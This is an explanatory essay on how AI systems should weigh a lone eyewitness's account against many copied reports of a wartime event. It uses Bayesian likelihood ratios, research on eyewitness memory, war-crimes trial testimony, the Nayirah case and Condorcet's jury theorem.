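# How AI Systems Should Weigh Eyewitness Testimony Against Aggregated Text in War Reporting

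## Where war reports come from and how they reach an AI system

War reporting is the gathering and publishing of accounts of what happened in an armed conflict, such as who fired on what, who died and who gave the order. Few people witness any one event in a war. Many more write about it afterwards, and much of what they write repeats what a government, an army or another news outlet has already said. AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now answer many people's questions about wars, mostly by drawing on this writing. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. The problem is how much weight these systems should give one eyewitness when a thousand pages carry a different account.

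*Eyewitness testimony* is a person's report of what they themselves perceived of an event. *Aggregated text* is the articles, posts and reference pages about the event that a model learned from or that a search retrieves for it. The two overlap. When a newspaper article quotes a witness, for example, the quotation is testimony and the article is part of the aggregated text.

### Who reports a wartime event

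Suppose a missile hits an apartment block before dawn. Residents know when it hit, which floors collapsed and who was at home, but they rarely know who fired it. Medics arrive later and can describe injuries and casualty numbers better than causes. Soldiers nearby may know more than anyone, but they can also be a party to the dispute and may have the strongest reasons to keep quiet or lie. Local reporters occasionally see the strike themselves. More often they arrive within the hour and interview people who did, so a single article can mix what the reporter saw, such as the rubble, with what others described, such as a neighbour's account of the aircraft.

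The ministry's spokesman saw nothing himself, but his statement may rest on radar tracks, flight logs or hospital registers that no resident has. It can therefore be better evidence than testimony on some points, especially whose weapon it was. *State-aligned media*, meaning outlets that a government in the dispute owns or directs, or that follow its line closely, then repeat the statement to a wider audience. Monitoring groups such as Human Rights Watch come last, comparing testimony with pictures and records, mostly after the fact and often from a distance.

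None of these kinds of source is always right. Witnesses are frightened, and it is often dark. Some pass on a neighbour's account as their own, and some lie for their side. Ministries often tell the truth, including when it suits them. Even careful monitors get individual cases wrong. In September 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group in New York, finished reviewing its record of journalists and media workers killed in Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territory since October 2023. It removed 22 names because of new information (CPJ, 2026). The 22 had appeared in listings of combatants, according to The Straits Times' *Journalist group drops 22 from Gaza war dead after listed as combatants* (2026). Anyone who had said a month earlier that the list included some fighters would have been right, despite contradicting a respected monitor. The review did not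 change CPJ's main finding that Israel had killed more journalists than any other country.

An AI system needs to weigh each report by what its source was in a position to know, how often that source is right about such things, and whether the report adds new information. Always deferring to witnesses would fail, as would always deferring to officials.

### Why there are so few witnesses

UNESCO, the United Nations agency whose work includes press freedom, counted 189 journalists killed in conflict zones in 2024 and 2025, according to *ЮНЕСКО* (2026), a summary of the agency's findings in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That was 24% more than in the two years before and the most since 2014–2015. Drone strikes caused 40% of the deaths in combat areas. The country figures include at least 62 journalists killed in Palestine, 14 in Sudan, 12 in Ukraine and two in Russia. Maria Zakharova of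 Russia's foreign ministry disputed the count, complaining that UNESCO had again ignored Russian journalists killed by Ukrainian forces.

Other reporters make themselves less visible to stay alive. In January 2025 the visual journalist Ahmed Chihadeh was covering the return of displaced people to Houla, a town in southern Lebanon, when he came under Israeli drone fire. He took off his press vest and hid his camera (Sabanekh and Durgham, 2026, *‘I do not feel safe’*). A reporter who hides his camera takes fewer pictures, and one who removes his vest is harder to identify as press in other people's footage. Residents have similar reasons to stay silent and usually have less protection. Someone who describes a strike to a foreign outlet may have to keep living under the authority that carried it out, or under one that wants the story told differently.

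Governments also restrict reporters' access and cut off communications. After October 2023, Israel kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza on their own, which left nearly all the first-hand reporting to Palestinians who lived there. Iran cut most of its population off from the global internet for several days during its war with Israel in June 2025. A blackout delays witnesses' accounts, sometimes until the first official version has spread worldwide. By then, a witness whose account differs has to contradict an established story.

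Satellite images can partly replace people on the ground, but companies control the supply. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, commercial providers restricted their images of the Middle East. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that the limits had significantly delayed verification.

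### How a claim travels

A claim's *source chain* is the path it takes from the first person to make it to the page someone is reading. A short chain might run from a resident to a local reporter to a news agency. Longer chains add newspapers that buy the agency's copy, websites that rewrite the newspapers' stories, posts that summarise the websites, and an encyclopedia entry that cites two of the newspapers as if they were independent sources.

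CPJ's review is a convenient example because most of the steps between source and reader are visible. CPJ published its findings, and The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, ran a story about them the same day. Above the story, the newspaper placed a summary that it labels as AI-generated, which gives the revised number of journalists whose deaths CPJ attributes to Israel as 191. A reader who takes the number from that summary is relying on a program's summary of a newspaper's account of CPJ's findings. The number may well be correct, but an error at any step would carry through to every later one, and the reader would have no way of telling where it came in.

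Some people deliberately build chains of reports to hide where a claim came from. In MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts*, Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies state propaganda, described a case from the 1980s. The KGB, the Soviet security service, wanted the world to believe that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus. It planted the story in an Indian newspaper it had founded, then used that article as the source for further articles in other outlets. Readers of the later articles saw a story from the foreign press, with no sign of Moscow's involvement. The operation took years, and Linvill says that influence campaigns now go through the same process in days or hours.

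### Training text and retrieval

Reports of an event reach a language model by two routes, which differ in speed and in how much of the source chain they preserve.

*Training text* is the older route. Developers collect vast amounts of writing, much of it from the web, strip out menus and layout, discard what looks like spam or duplication, and train the model on the rest. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text. The training software compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that similar predictions will be slightly better next time. After enough of this, the model can produce fluent statements about the world. It stores the adjusted numbers rather than a collection of the documents it learned from.

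This process can separate testimony from its speaker and date. The byline may have been removed with the page layout. Even where an article included a phrase such as "said a woman who lives on the third floor", the trained model may retain her claim but not who made it. Models do retain some attributions, most reliably the famous ones that many pages repeat, but testimony from a resident of a bombed building seldom becomes famous. A first report on Monday and its correction on Thursday both affect the same numbers in the model, and the Monday version may have had more copies. Anything that happened after the developers stopped collecting text is absent, which for a current war can mean most of the war.

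The record of who got a report from whom is preserved worst. Developers can find and remove word-for-word copies fairly easily, but an agency report that forty newsrooms have each rephrased looks like forty different texts, and the model trains on all of them.

*Retrieval* is the step in which an AI system searches for documents and gives them to the model. When a user asks about last night's strike, for example, the system turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The system copies some of those pages, or passages from them, into the text that the model receives along with the question. The model then writes its answer, often with links. The process can take seconds and can find an article published that morning.

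Retrieval preserves more information about a source than training does. A retrieved page usually comes with a web address, an outlet's name and some kind of date. The outlet's name identifies the publisher but not who saw the event. If the system passes on only a passage, it may leave out an attribution, such as "according to the defence ministry", that appeared two paragraphs earlier. The date may be that of the last edit, hours or months after the claim first appeared. A search can return only what is in its index, so it may miss testimony given in a voice message or a closed chat group. It may also miss testimony in a language the query did not use.

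Counts of journalists killed show why such details matter. UNESCO counts at least 62 killed in Palestine over two calendar years, while CPJ counts 191 deaths since 7 October 2023 that it attributes to Israel. The organisations also use their own criteria for who counts as a journalist. A model given only the two totals could try to resolve a conflict that may not exist.

Pictures lose the information about where they came from in much the same way. C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin to an image, but Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign images at capture and most platforms do not show users the record. She said "provenance isn't yet a factor" for the war in Iran.

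### How many people get news from AI

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for news vary with the survey question. The broadest survey is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at Oxford University, which draws on YouGov responses from almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. Use for news is 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest.

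In the United States, 15% of adults get news from chatbots often or sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,166 adults in August 2026. It did not limit the question to a particular week, which probably explains part of the gap between its figure and the others.

Surveys that ask about "news" likely miss much of how people use AI to learn about wars, because someone who asks a chatbot who controls a town, or how a war began, may not think of that as getting the news. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 9% of people in six countries use AI for news, but 38% had used it to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. 57% had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine, whether or not they were looking for one. The Reuters Institute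 found that Google withholds these answers for many searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions, including questions about the Iran war. People may therefore see AI accounts of a wartime event more often in the weeks and years afterward than on the day it happens.

Simon's figures come from a survey of the nine countries in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026): Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey did not include Ukraine, Sudan, Lebanon or Iran, so the figures describe people who mostly ask about wars from far away and can check an answer only against other text.

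Many people who get news from chatbots do not check where it came from. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so this is roughly four or five in every ten users, and people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys. If the chatbot's answer omits who spoke and how they knew, users who don't click through will usually not find out. A third of chatbot news users also leave the weighing of sources to the chatbot by asking it whether a source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak.

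### The two errors

An AI system that answers a question about a disputed event can repeat a false claim or dismiss a witness's true account.

The war in Iran produced examples of both errors. The Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted what it said were satellite images of an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. According to the Reuters Institute, the images were AI-generated and the post drew almost a million views. A system that believed the post, or a page that repeated it, would make the first error. The second occurred after the strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, when opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed authentic pictures of the casualties as fakes. The Iranian government had every reason to publicise the pictures, and its opponents' distrust of it led them to reject true evidence.

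Chatbots have both presented false claims and left out or dismissed true testimony, and these errors do different damage. A user or journalist can see and challenge a false claim, but when a chatbot omits or dismisses a true account, the user may never learn that there was anything to challenge. Where there are few witnesses, that account may also have been the only one.

Safeguards against believing false testimony tend to make an AI system reject true testimony, and vice versa. A system that requires several published confirmations before it believes a claim will repeat fewer fabrications, but it will also reject the account of a lone survivor whom no newsroom has covered. If it relaxes that requirement enough to accept her account, it will also accept fabricated ones. The system can instead say that "accounts differ", which is sometimes the honest answer, but when the evidence favours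 the witness, this makes the denial seem more credible than it is.

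## What one witness's report is worth

To judge how far a witness's report should change belief in a claim, a listener needs to know how likely the witness would be to give that report if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule combines these two probabilities with what the listener had reason to believe beforehand. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 75%, for example, is odds of 3 to 1.

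posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds that a claim is true before the listener hears the report, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however vivid the report is.

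### A village and a denial

In an invented case, a ministry announces that its army has taken a village, and a resident says on the phone that it has not. The prior odds of capture are 1 to 1. The resident would deny the capture with probability 0.80 if it had not happened and 0.15 if it had. The likelihood ratio for capture is therefore 0.15 / 0.80, or about 0.19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.19 to 1, or about a 16% probability of capture.

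That figure accounts only for the denial. Under the same rule, we would also multiply by the likelihood ratio of the ministry's announcement, but only once, however many articles copied it.

The 0.80 is below 1 because an honest resident might be in a cellar, unsure, or unwilling to talk to strangers. The 0.15 covers all the ways she might deny a capture that did happen. The soldiers may have come in on the far side of the village. She may support the other army, or she may think that a patrol at the crossroads doesn't count as "taking" the place.

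The result also depends on how probable the capture was before she denied it. If the army had already surrounded the village and the prior odds of capture were 4 to 1, the same denial from an equally reliable witness would lower the odds to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%.

Changes in her circumstances change the two probabilities. The figures below are also invented, and all start from even odds.

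| The resident | Denies it if there was no capture | Denies it if there was a capture | Likelihood ratio for capture | Probability of capture after her denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on the main street and talks freely | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Left two days earlier and relies on neighbours | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Supports the other army and would usually deny a defeat | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 45% |
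| Fears that the ministry's army will punish her for contradicting it | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 9% |

The frightened resident is the least likely of the four to deny the capture, but her denial is the strongest evidence. Fear of the ministry's army usually keeps her quiet, especially if its soldiers are already outside. If she denies the capture anyway, she probably has a reason. Fear of the other army, however, would push her to deny a real capture. So the listener has to know whom a witness fears and what they want her to say.

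### Memory and other people's accounts

Honest witnesses can also be wrong, often because they have heard somebody else's version. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on this. In it, 195 students saw 30 slides of a road accident, each for about three seconds. One slide showed a red Datsun at a stop sign for half of the students and at a yield sign for the other half. Immediately afterwards they answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned the sign in passing and, for about half of the students, named the wrong one. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, they had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of the misled students, which is worse than guessing.

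When the question students had read mentioned the true sign, they chose that sign about 75% of the time, and when it mentioned a false sign, they chose the false one 59% of the time. A student's agreement with what she had read therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Her disagreement is slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 1.6 against the sign in the question. In another of the experiments, students who had read nothing about a sign were right up to 87% of the time when tested at once, a ratio of nearly 7, but those tested two days later were guessing.

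By this measure, a resident's report that contradicts the radio's account is better evidence than one that confirms it, and a report from a resident who hasn't heard the radio may be better than either.

Loftus and colleagues also tested whether the misled students remembered the right sign and just went along with the questionnaire. They told a further group what the study was about and asked them to report both the sign they saw and the sign in the question. Of the misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only 12% got both right. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the work online with an accident filmed in the game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again did worse. Some deference does seem to be involved, because the effect shrank, though it did not disappear, when the researchers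 added more answer options and had participants bet points on their answers.

The cause makes little difference to someone reading a finished statement, since the other account is in the report either way. It matters more to an interviewer, because a witness who is deferring may still be able to give her own memory if asked to separate what she saw from what she heard.

The misinformation effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis, statistically pools the results of 480 studies with 59,079 participants. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect for psychology. But the results varied so much between studies that no single discount would suit every witness who has heard a rumour.

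Wars often create conditions that make witnesses more likely to accept false details. *The history of an idea* (2025), by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, reviews experiments in which false details took hold more often after three exposures than after one, and more often still when they came in different forms, such as speech and writing. Delay also makes people more susceptible, and severe stress during the event usually does too. In one study in the review, military personnel went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation as part of their training, and some later accepted false details about the room or about who had questioned them.

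People can form false memories of real attacks, too. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (Loftus, 2005) describes a study of people's memories of a terrorist bombing in Russia a few years earlier. The researchers led some participants to remember wounded animals at the scene, although they had seen none.

Interviewers can introduce errors as well. In a 1974 experiment that Loftus and colleagues recount, people who had watched a film of a car crash gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" rather than "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none. An interviewer who asks a resident when the massacre began has made the same mistake. Chatbot interviewers can make it too, and in a 2024 experiment in the same review they produced more false memories in witnesses than a conventional interview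 did. One meta-analysis found that warning people afterwards that they may have heard false information cut its effect by nearly half, although in some studies the warnings did nothing.

### When confidence is informative

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that how well a witness's confidence indicates accuracy depends on when and how the witness was asked. They therefore reject both the common belief that a confident witness is a reliable one and the instructions of several American courts that juries give confidence little or no weight.

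Researchers reanalysed experiments in which people watched a mock crime and then tried to identify the culprit in a lineup. A fair lineup has one suspect, who does not stand out, and the others are known to be innocent. Fifteen of the experiments used a 100-point confidence scale. On average, witnesses who picked the suspect were right 97.1% of the time when their confidence was 90 to 100, and 63.7% of the time when it was 0 to 20.

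In most of these experiments half of the lineups contained the culprit, so the prior odds were even and the odds that an identification was correct equal its likelihood ratio. That ratio is about 33 for a highly confident identification and about 1.8 for an unconfident one. The 97% accuracy of highly confident witnesses would fall to about 89% if police put the real culprit in only one lineup in five, because the prior odds would then be 1 to 4.

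Unfair lineups reduce accuracy more. In one experiment, confident witnesses were right about 86% of the time when the lineup was fair, but only about 66% of the time when the suspect was the only person in it with the culprit's distinctive feature, such as a black eye. Even the 86% is well below the usual figure, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why.

Witnesses' confidence also grows with encouragement. After a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect", mistaken witnesses became more confident by about one standard deviation. They also remembered having been more confident from the start and having had a better view. In a well-known case from the 1980s, Jennifer Thompson identified Ronald Cotton as her rapist. She looked at the photographs for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". After the police encouraged her, she was certain at his trial, and Cotton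 spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

A resident who has given the same interview to six grateful news crews has had a lot of this kind of encouragement, so her confidence in the sixth is weak evidence that her account is accurate. If a recording of the first interview survives, her hesitations in it are more informative than her later fluency, but the first interview is rarely quoted.

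### How far the laboratory carries over

Recognising a thief in a lineup is very different from reporting a bombardment. Wixted and Wells limited their review to adults recognising faces and left out the recall of details. Participants rated their confidence within five minutes. A survivor of a massacre may give her first account weeks later, after discussing it with others who were there, and an interviewer will ask her about times, numbers, uniforms and orders rather than one face. Asking her whose soldiers they were has no equivalent of a fair lineup, and a question that names only one army is closer to an unfair one. So neither the 97% nor the 41% from the road-sign experiment applies to her.

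Some differences favour the resident. The students glimpsed a sign for three seconds and had no reason to care about it, whereas she may watch soldiers occupy her street for three days, and she knows the street. Most of the memory experiments test details like the colour of an armband, which are much easier to get wrong than whether troops are living in the school. Researchers have planted memories of whole false events, in around 30% of participants across one pooled analysis, but mostly through repeated suggestive interviews about childhood.

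In *Deconstructing the Epistemic Challenges to Mass Atrocity Prosecutions*, an essay for the journal Humanity, the legal scholar Nancy Combs describes research on victims of repeated, similar crimes. These victims tend to blend the incidents into one general "script memory", and can usually describe the pattern with reasonable accuracy but not the individual incidents. After months of shelling, a resident may thus be right that shells came from the eastern ridge most mornings but wrong that they did so on the morning the clinic burned. An AI system that treats her as simply reliable or unreliable will misjudge one of the two statements.

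The direction of these effects carries over best. An early account is generally better than a late one, and a witness's agreement with other versions is usually less informative if the witness has already encountered them. Estimating the size of these effects requires evidence from settings closer to war.

### Witnesses in war-crimes trials

International criminal trials are closer to war reporting, because lawyers question witnesses to real atrocities at length and courts keep the transcripts. For *Fact-Finding without Facts* (2010), Combs read many of these transcripts from the tribunals for Rwanda and Sierra Leone and the special panels in East Timor. In all the completed Sierra Leone cases and a handful of Rwandan ones, more than half of the prosecution witnesses seriously contradicted their own pretrial statements when they testified. The contradictions were about what the crime was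 or what the defendant did just as often as they were about dates or places.

A contradiction shows that at least one version is wrong, but not that the witness lied. Nearly every witness to the facts spoke through an interpreter, some through more than one. Many could not read maps or tell the time, or had never had to give a distance in numbers. Some would not speak directly about subjects that were taboo for them, and foreign judges could mistake this for evasion. Investigators had written down the earlier statements under the same difficulties, so they may have made the mistake.

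Combs thinks that some witnesses lied and others made honest mistakes. In more than 90% of the Rwanda tribunal cases she reviewed, defence and prosecution witnesses directly contradicted each other, often over an alibi. She cites ethnic loyalties and the financial help that tribunals gave witnesses as reasons to lie. Some contradiction is expected because cases that go to trial are disputed, but Combs found far more than is common in domestic courts.

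Her figures can't serve as an error rate for war witnesses in general. She left out the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where differences of language and education between witnesses and court staff distorted testimony less. That tribunal also had many documents to check witnesses against, while the Rwandan convictions rested almost entirely on testimony. And a resident telling a reporter what happened the night before has had far less time to forget than a witness testifying years later, though the resident may be in at least as much danger.

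Interference with witnesses has been a constant problem at the International Criminal Court. *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* (Mehandru and Koenig) reports the prosecutor's finding that it may have occurred in eight of the first nine cases. In the 2012 trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, judges rejected nine of 36 witnesses as not credible, after evidence that intermediaries working for the prosecution may have coached them to lie about having been child soldiers. The court had used local intermediaries because it thought meeting its own staff would endanger the witnesses. In 2016 it convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four others over false testimony from 14 witnesses.

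In terms of the village example, coaching makes a witness more likely to give the report even if it is false. This moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, and the listener may see no sign of the coaching.

### The Nayirah testimony

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl known only as Nayirah spoke to a human-rights caucus of the US Congress. She said she had volunteered at a hospital in Kuwait and had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. In December, Amnesty International cited her testimony in a report that also quoted an unnamed Red Crescent doctor. He said that 312 premature babies had died this way and that he had buried 72 of them himself. In January, an article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) called the story of mass murder untrue, but said there were thousands of real examples of Iraqi brutality.

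Nayirah turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton was working for Kuwait. According to MERIP (1992), a publisher of research on the Middle East, the firm tested horror stories on focus groups, apparently chose the incubator story as the most moving, and coached Nayirah and other supposed eyewitnesses. Hill & Knowlton denied any wrongdoing. *The company that brought you the Gulf War*, an article in the left-wing Australian paper Green Left, is hostile to Hill & Knowlton but reports the journalist John MacArthur's view that nobody could prove the firm had invented the story. The same article describes another witness, who told a United Nations forum that he was a doctor and had supervised the burial of 120 babies. He was a dentist, and he later admitted he did not know how the babies had died or how many there were.

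Nayirah's account had most of the features that make people trust testimony. It was first-person, specific and emotional, and there appeared to be other witnesses. Iraqi forces were killing civilians, and the high prior odds of another atrocity also made her account believable. The audience didn't know her surname or how she had come to testify.

How a witness was found can matter more than how truthful she is. In the village example, suppose the other army wants to rebut the ministry and can telephone 20 residents, then choose one to put on air. Each resident has a 15% chance of denying a capture that did happen. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 will deny it is 96%. If there was no capture, the chance is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio of the broadcast is therefore about 0.96, and the probability of capture falls from 50% to 49%. If a reporter instead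 called one resident at random and heard the same denial, the probability would fall to 16%, even if the transcripts of the two interviews were identical.

An AI system has reason to check who put a witness forward, and to give her testimony less weight if that party has a stake in the story. This is not a reason to assume she is lying, because governments and campaigners also put forward truthful witnesses, who may have no other way to reach an audience.

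### Whether a witness needs outside support

The two probabilities in the village example are so far only assumptions. Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles a listener to make such assumptions about a stranger.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). But he held that we are right to trust reports only because experience has shown us that reports of that kind usually match the facts. Philosophers now call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary learning from observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionism requires the hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those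 reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony.

On this view, a lone resident's report may not need a second witness. The listener's past experience of people describing their own streets could be enough. But a listener who has no such experience, or has it only from peacetime, has no basis for the 0.80 and 0.15 figures and should suspend judgment.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, treated belief as the default. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Children believe nearly everything at first and learn from experience when not to. For Reid, the resident deserves belief until something counts against her, such as a known lie or a poor view. This protects a witness whom nobody can vouch for, including one whom listeners would discount because of who she is, a wrong philosophers call testimonial injustice. It would also have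 favored believing Nayirah until someone discovered that she was the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter.

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady made the best-known reply to Hume. Hume says experience shows that testimony is reliable, and Coady asks whose experience he means. One person's own experience is far too little, because hardly anyone has checked more than a tiny share of the reports they rely on about births, distant countries or history. If Hume means the shared experience of mankind, we know of that mostly through testimony, so the argument is circular. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes Coady's conclusion as a kind of fundamentalism, in which testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

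Coady's reply works well against the demand that all trust in testimony rest on something else, but it gives less reason to trust a particular resident in a particular war. Although people could not know much without relying on one another, they may still be unreliable about whose army holds a village when one side may shoot them for the answer. A reductionist can also make a weaker demand than the one Hume's critics attack, and ask only for some reason to trust this kind of witness on this kind of question.

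Reid's default does not settle the village case either, because the ministry's announcement is also testimony. If both speakers deserve belief until there is reason for doubt, each gives a reason to doubt the other, and the listener must again compare what each could see and what each stood to gain. Hume's demand is even harder to meet for an AI system that works only from text, because it has never watched a street and compared what it saw with a report. Nearly everything it could cite in favour of a source's reliability was written by other people, so the strict version of the rule would disqualify the ministry along with the resident.

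## When many reports are one report

The ministry announced that its army had taken the village. Suppose the ministry would announce this with probability 0.95 if the capture had happened and 0.40 if it had not. The announcement's likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.40, or 2.375, which raises the probability of capture from 50% to 70%. The resident's denial, with a ratio of about 0.19, lowers it to 31%.

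Suppose forty news sites carry the announcement. A program that counted every article as a separate report with the same ratio would multiply 2.375 by itself forty times and get about 10<sup>15</sup>. With odds that large, the probability of capture would stay close to 100% despite the resident's denial. But if all forty sites copied the ministry, they would have published the same story whether or not its soldiers were in the village. Their articles therefore add no evidence to the announcement, and the probability of capture is still 31%.

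Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the reports are *conditionally independent*, a condition Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) explain in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*. Given that the claim is true, or given that it is false, the probability of each report must not depend on the other reports. Their example of a case that fails this condition is an urn that holds either two black balls and one white, or one black and two white. If someone draws a black ball and keeps it out, drawing a second black ball proves that the urn held two. If the first ball had been white, drawing a black one next would only have doubled the odds that the urn held two black balls. An article's weight as evidence can likewise depend on which reports came before it.

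People can mistake repeated news reports for independent ones. *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (D'Ambrosio, 2013) uses the example of a listener who hears on the radio that the Chernobyl nuclear accident may have killed thousands. She doubts it at first, but comes to believe it as other stations and newspapers report the same. Days later she learns that every report came from one news agency story, which relied on a single unconfirmed telephone interview. D'Ambrosio's program put the probability at 0.7 after a radio report and 0.91 after a newspaper report that it assumed was independent. When he entered that both reports had the same source, the probability returned to 0.7. The program could make this correction because it had stored independence as an assumption it could withdraw, which a language model trained on both stories does not do.

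### When some of the articles are more than copies

Real newsrooms are rarely all copyists. Let *c* be the probability that an article copies the announcement. Otherwise its reporter investigates independently and would report a capture with the same probabilities as the ministry, 0.95 if it happened and 0.40 if it did not. Once the first article has carried the announcement, each of the other 39 has this likelihood ratio:

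[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.95] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.40]

The top line is the chance that the article reports a capture if there was one, either by copying or by finding out. The bottom line is the chance that it reports a capture if there was none.

| Probability of copying (*c*) | Ratio for each article | Combined factor from 39 articles | Probability of capture, after the resident's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
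| 0 | 2.375 | about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | almost 100% |
| 0.50 | 1.39 | about 410,000 | over 99.99% |
| 0.90 | 1.059 | 9.2 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 1.028 | 3.0 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 1.006 | 1.24 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 31% |

The answer changes from "probably captured" to "probably not" between 0.90 and 0.99, and few readers could tell those two values apart by looking at the articles.

The answer is so sensitive to *c* because agreement is informative only if some reporters could have disagreed. When *c* is 0.90, about four of the 39 reporters investigated for themselves. If there was no capture, each of those reporters had a 60% chance of not reporting one, so there was only a 9% chance that all 39 articles would carry the claim. If there was a capture, that chance was 82%. When *c* is 0.99, probably none of the reporters investigated for themselves, and all 39 articles would carry the claim 79% of the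 time if it were false and 98% of the time if it were true.

This calculation also assumes that we would have seen an article that didn't report a capture, but a search for news of the capture mostly returns pages that mention one. If 39 sites ran the story and another 200 looked into it and dropped it, the agreement among the 39 comes from the search, and the formula would greatly overstate how strongly that agreement supports the story.

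Knowing which articles are independent helps a lot. If we learned that exactly four were, their combined factor would be about 32, and if none were, it would be 1. The 9.2 in the table is the combined factor when we don't know which are independent.

### Copying with a check

Some copied reports add evidence. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines a student cheating in a logic exam. Anna has written one answer, Beth and Chad have written the opposite, and the student saw Chad copy from Beth. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to dismissing Chad's answer just because he copied it. She argues that his agreement adds some evidence if he checked Beth's reasoning first or had good grounds for thinking her reliable. Barnett's own test is whether someone who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's with certainty. If so, the two answers count as only one.

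Barnett's test works well for newsrooms. An editor who prints every ministry statement is perfectly predictable, so her article adds no evidence to the statement itself. Another editor phones someone in the district first, and so prints 90% of the true announcements and 45% of the false ones. Her article about a capture doubles the odds that the capture happened, even if every word came from the ministry.

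In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2023) (not the C. A. J. Coady who answered Hume) also rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing. He thinks its failure affects how we should treat rumours. If ten people passed on a rumour, and each would have stopped it had it sounded wrong, it has passed ten weak tests. In a war, however, what sounds wrong often depends on which side the listener supports, so a story of enemy cruelty can pass all ten tests because it suits everyone who hears it.

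### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a mathematical argument for trusting majorities. Suppose the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance approaches certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 41 about 90%, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

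Even a modest amount of copying can break the theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models voters who each follow an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise judge alone. The articles in the village example fit this model. The guarantee of near-certainty holds only while the probability of copying is below *m* / (1 + *m*), where *m* is the margin by which voters judging alone favour the truth. For voters who are right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, *m* is 0.2 and the limit is one in six.

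A very large group shows why. Suppose each voter copies the leader one time in five and otherwise votes independently, with a 60% chance of being right. When the leader is wrong, only 48% vote correctly (0.8 × 0.60), so the majority is wrong too. A million such voters are therefore right only as often as their leader. With a leader who is right 60% of the time, the other 999,999 add nothing, and with one who is right 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a Single voter, who is right 56% of the time. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that shared sources can "even reverse" Condorcet's result in this way.

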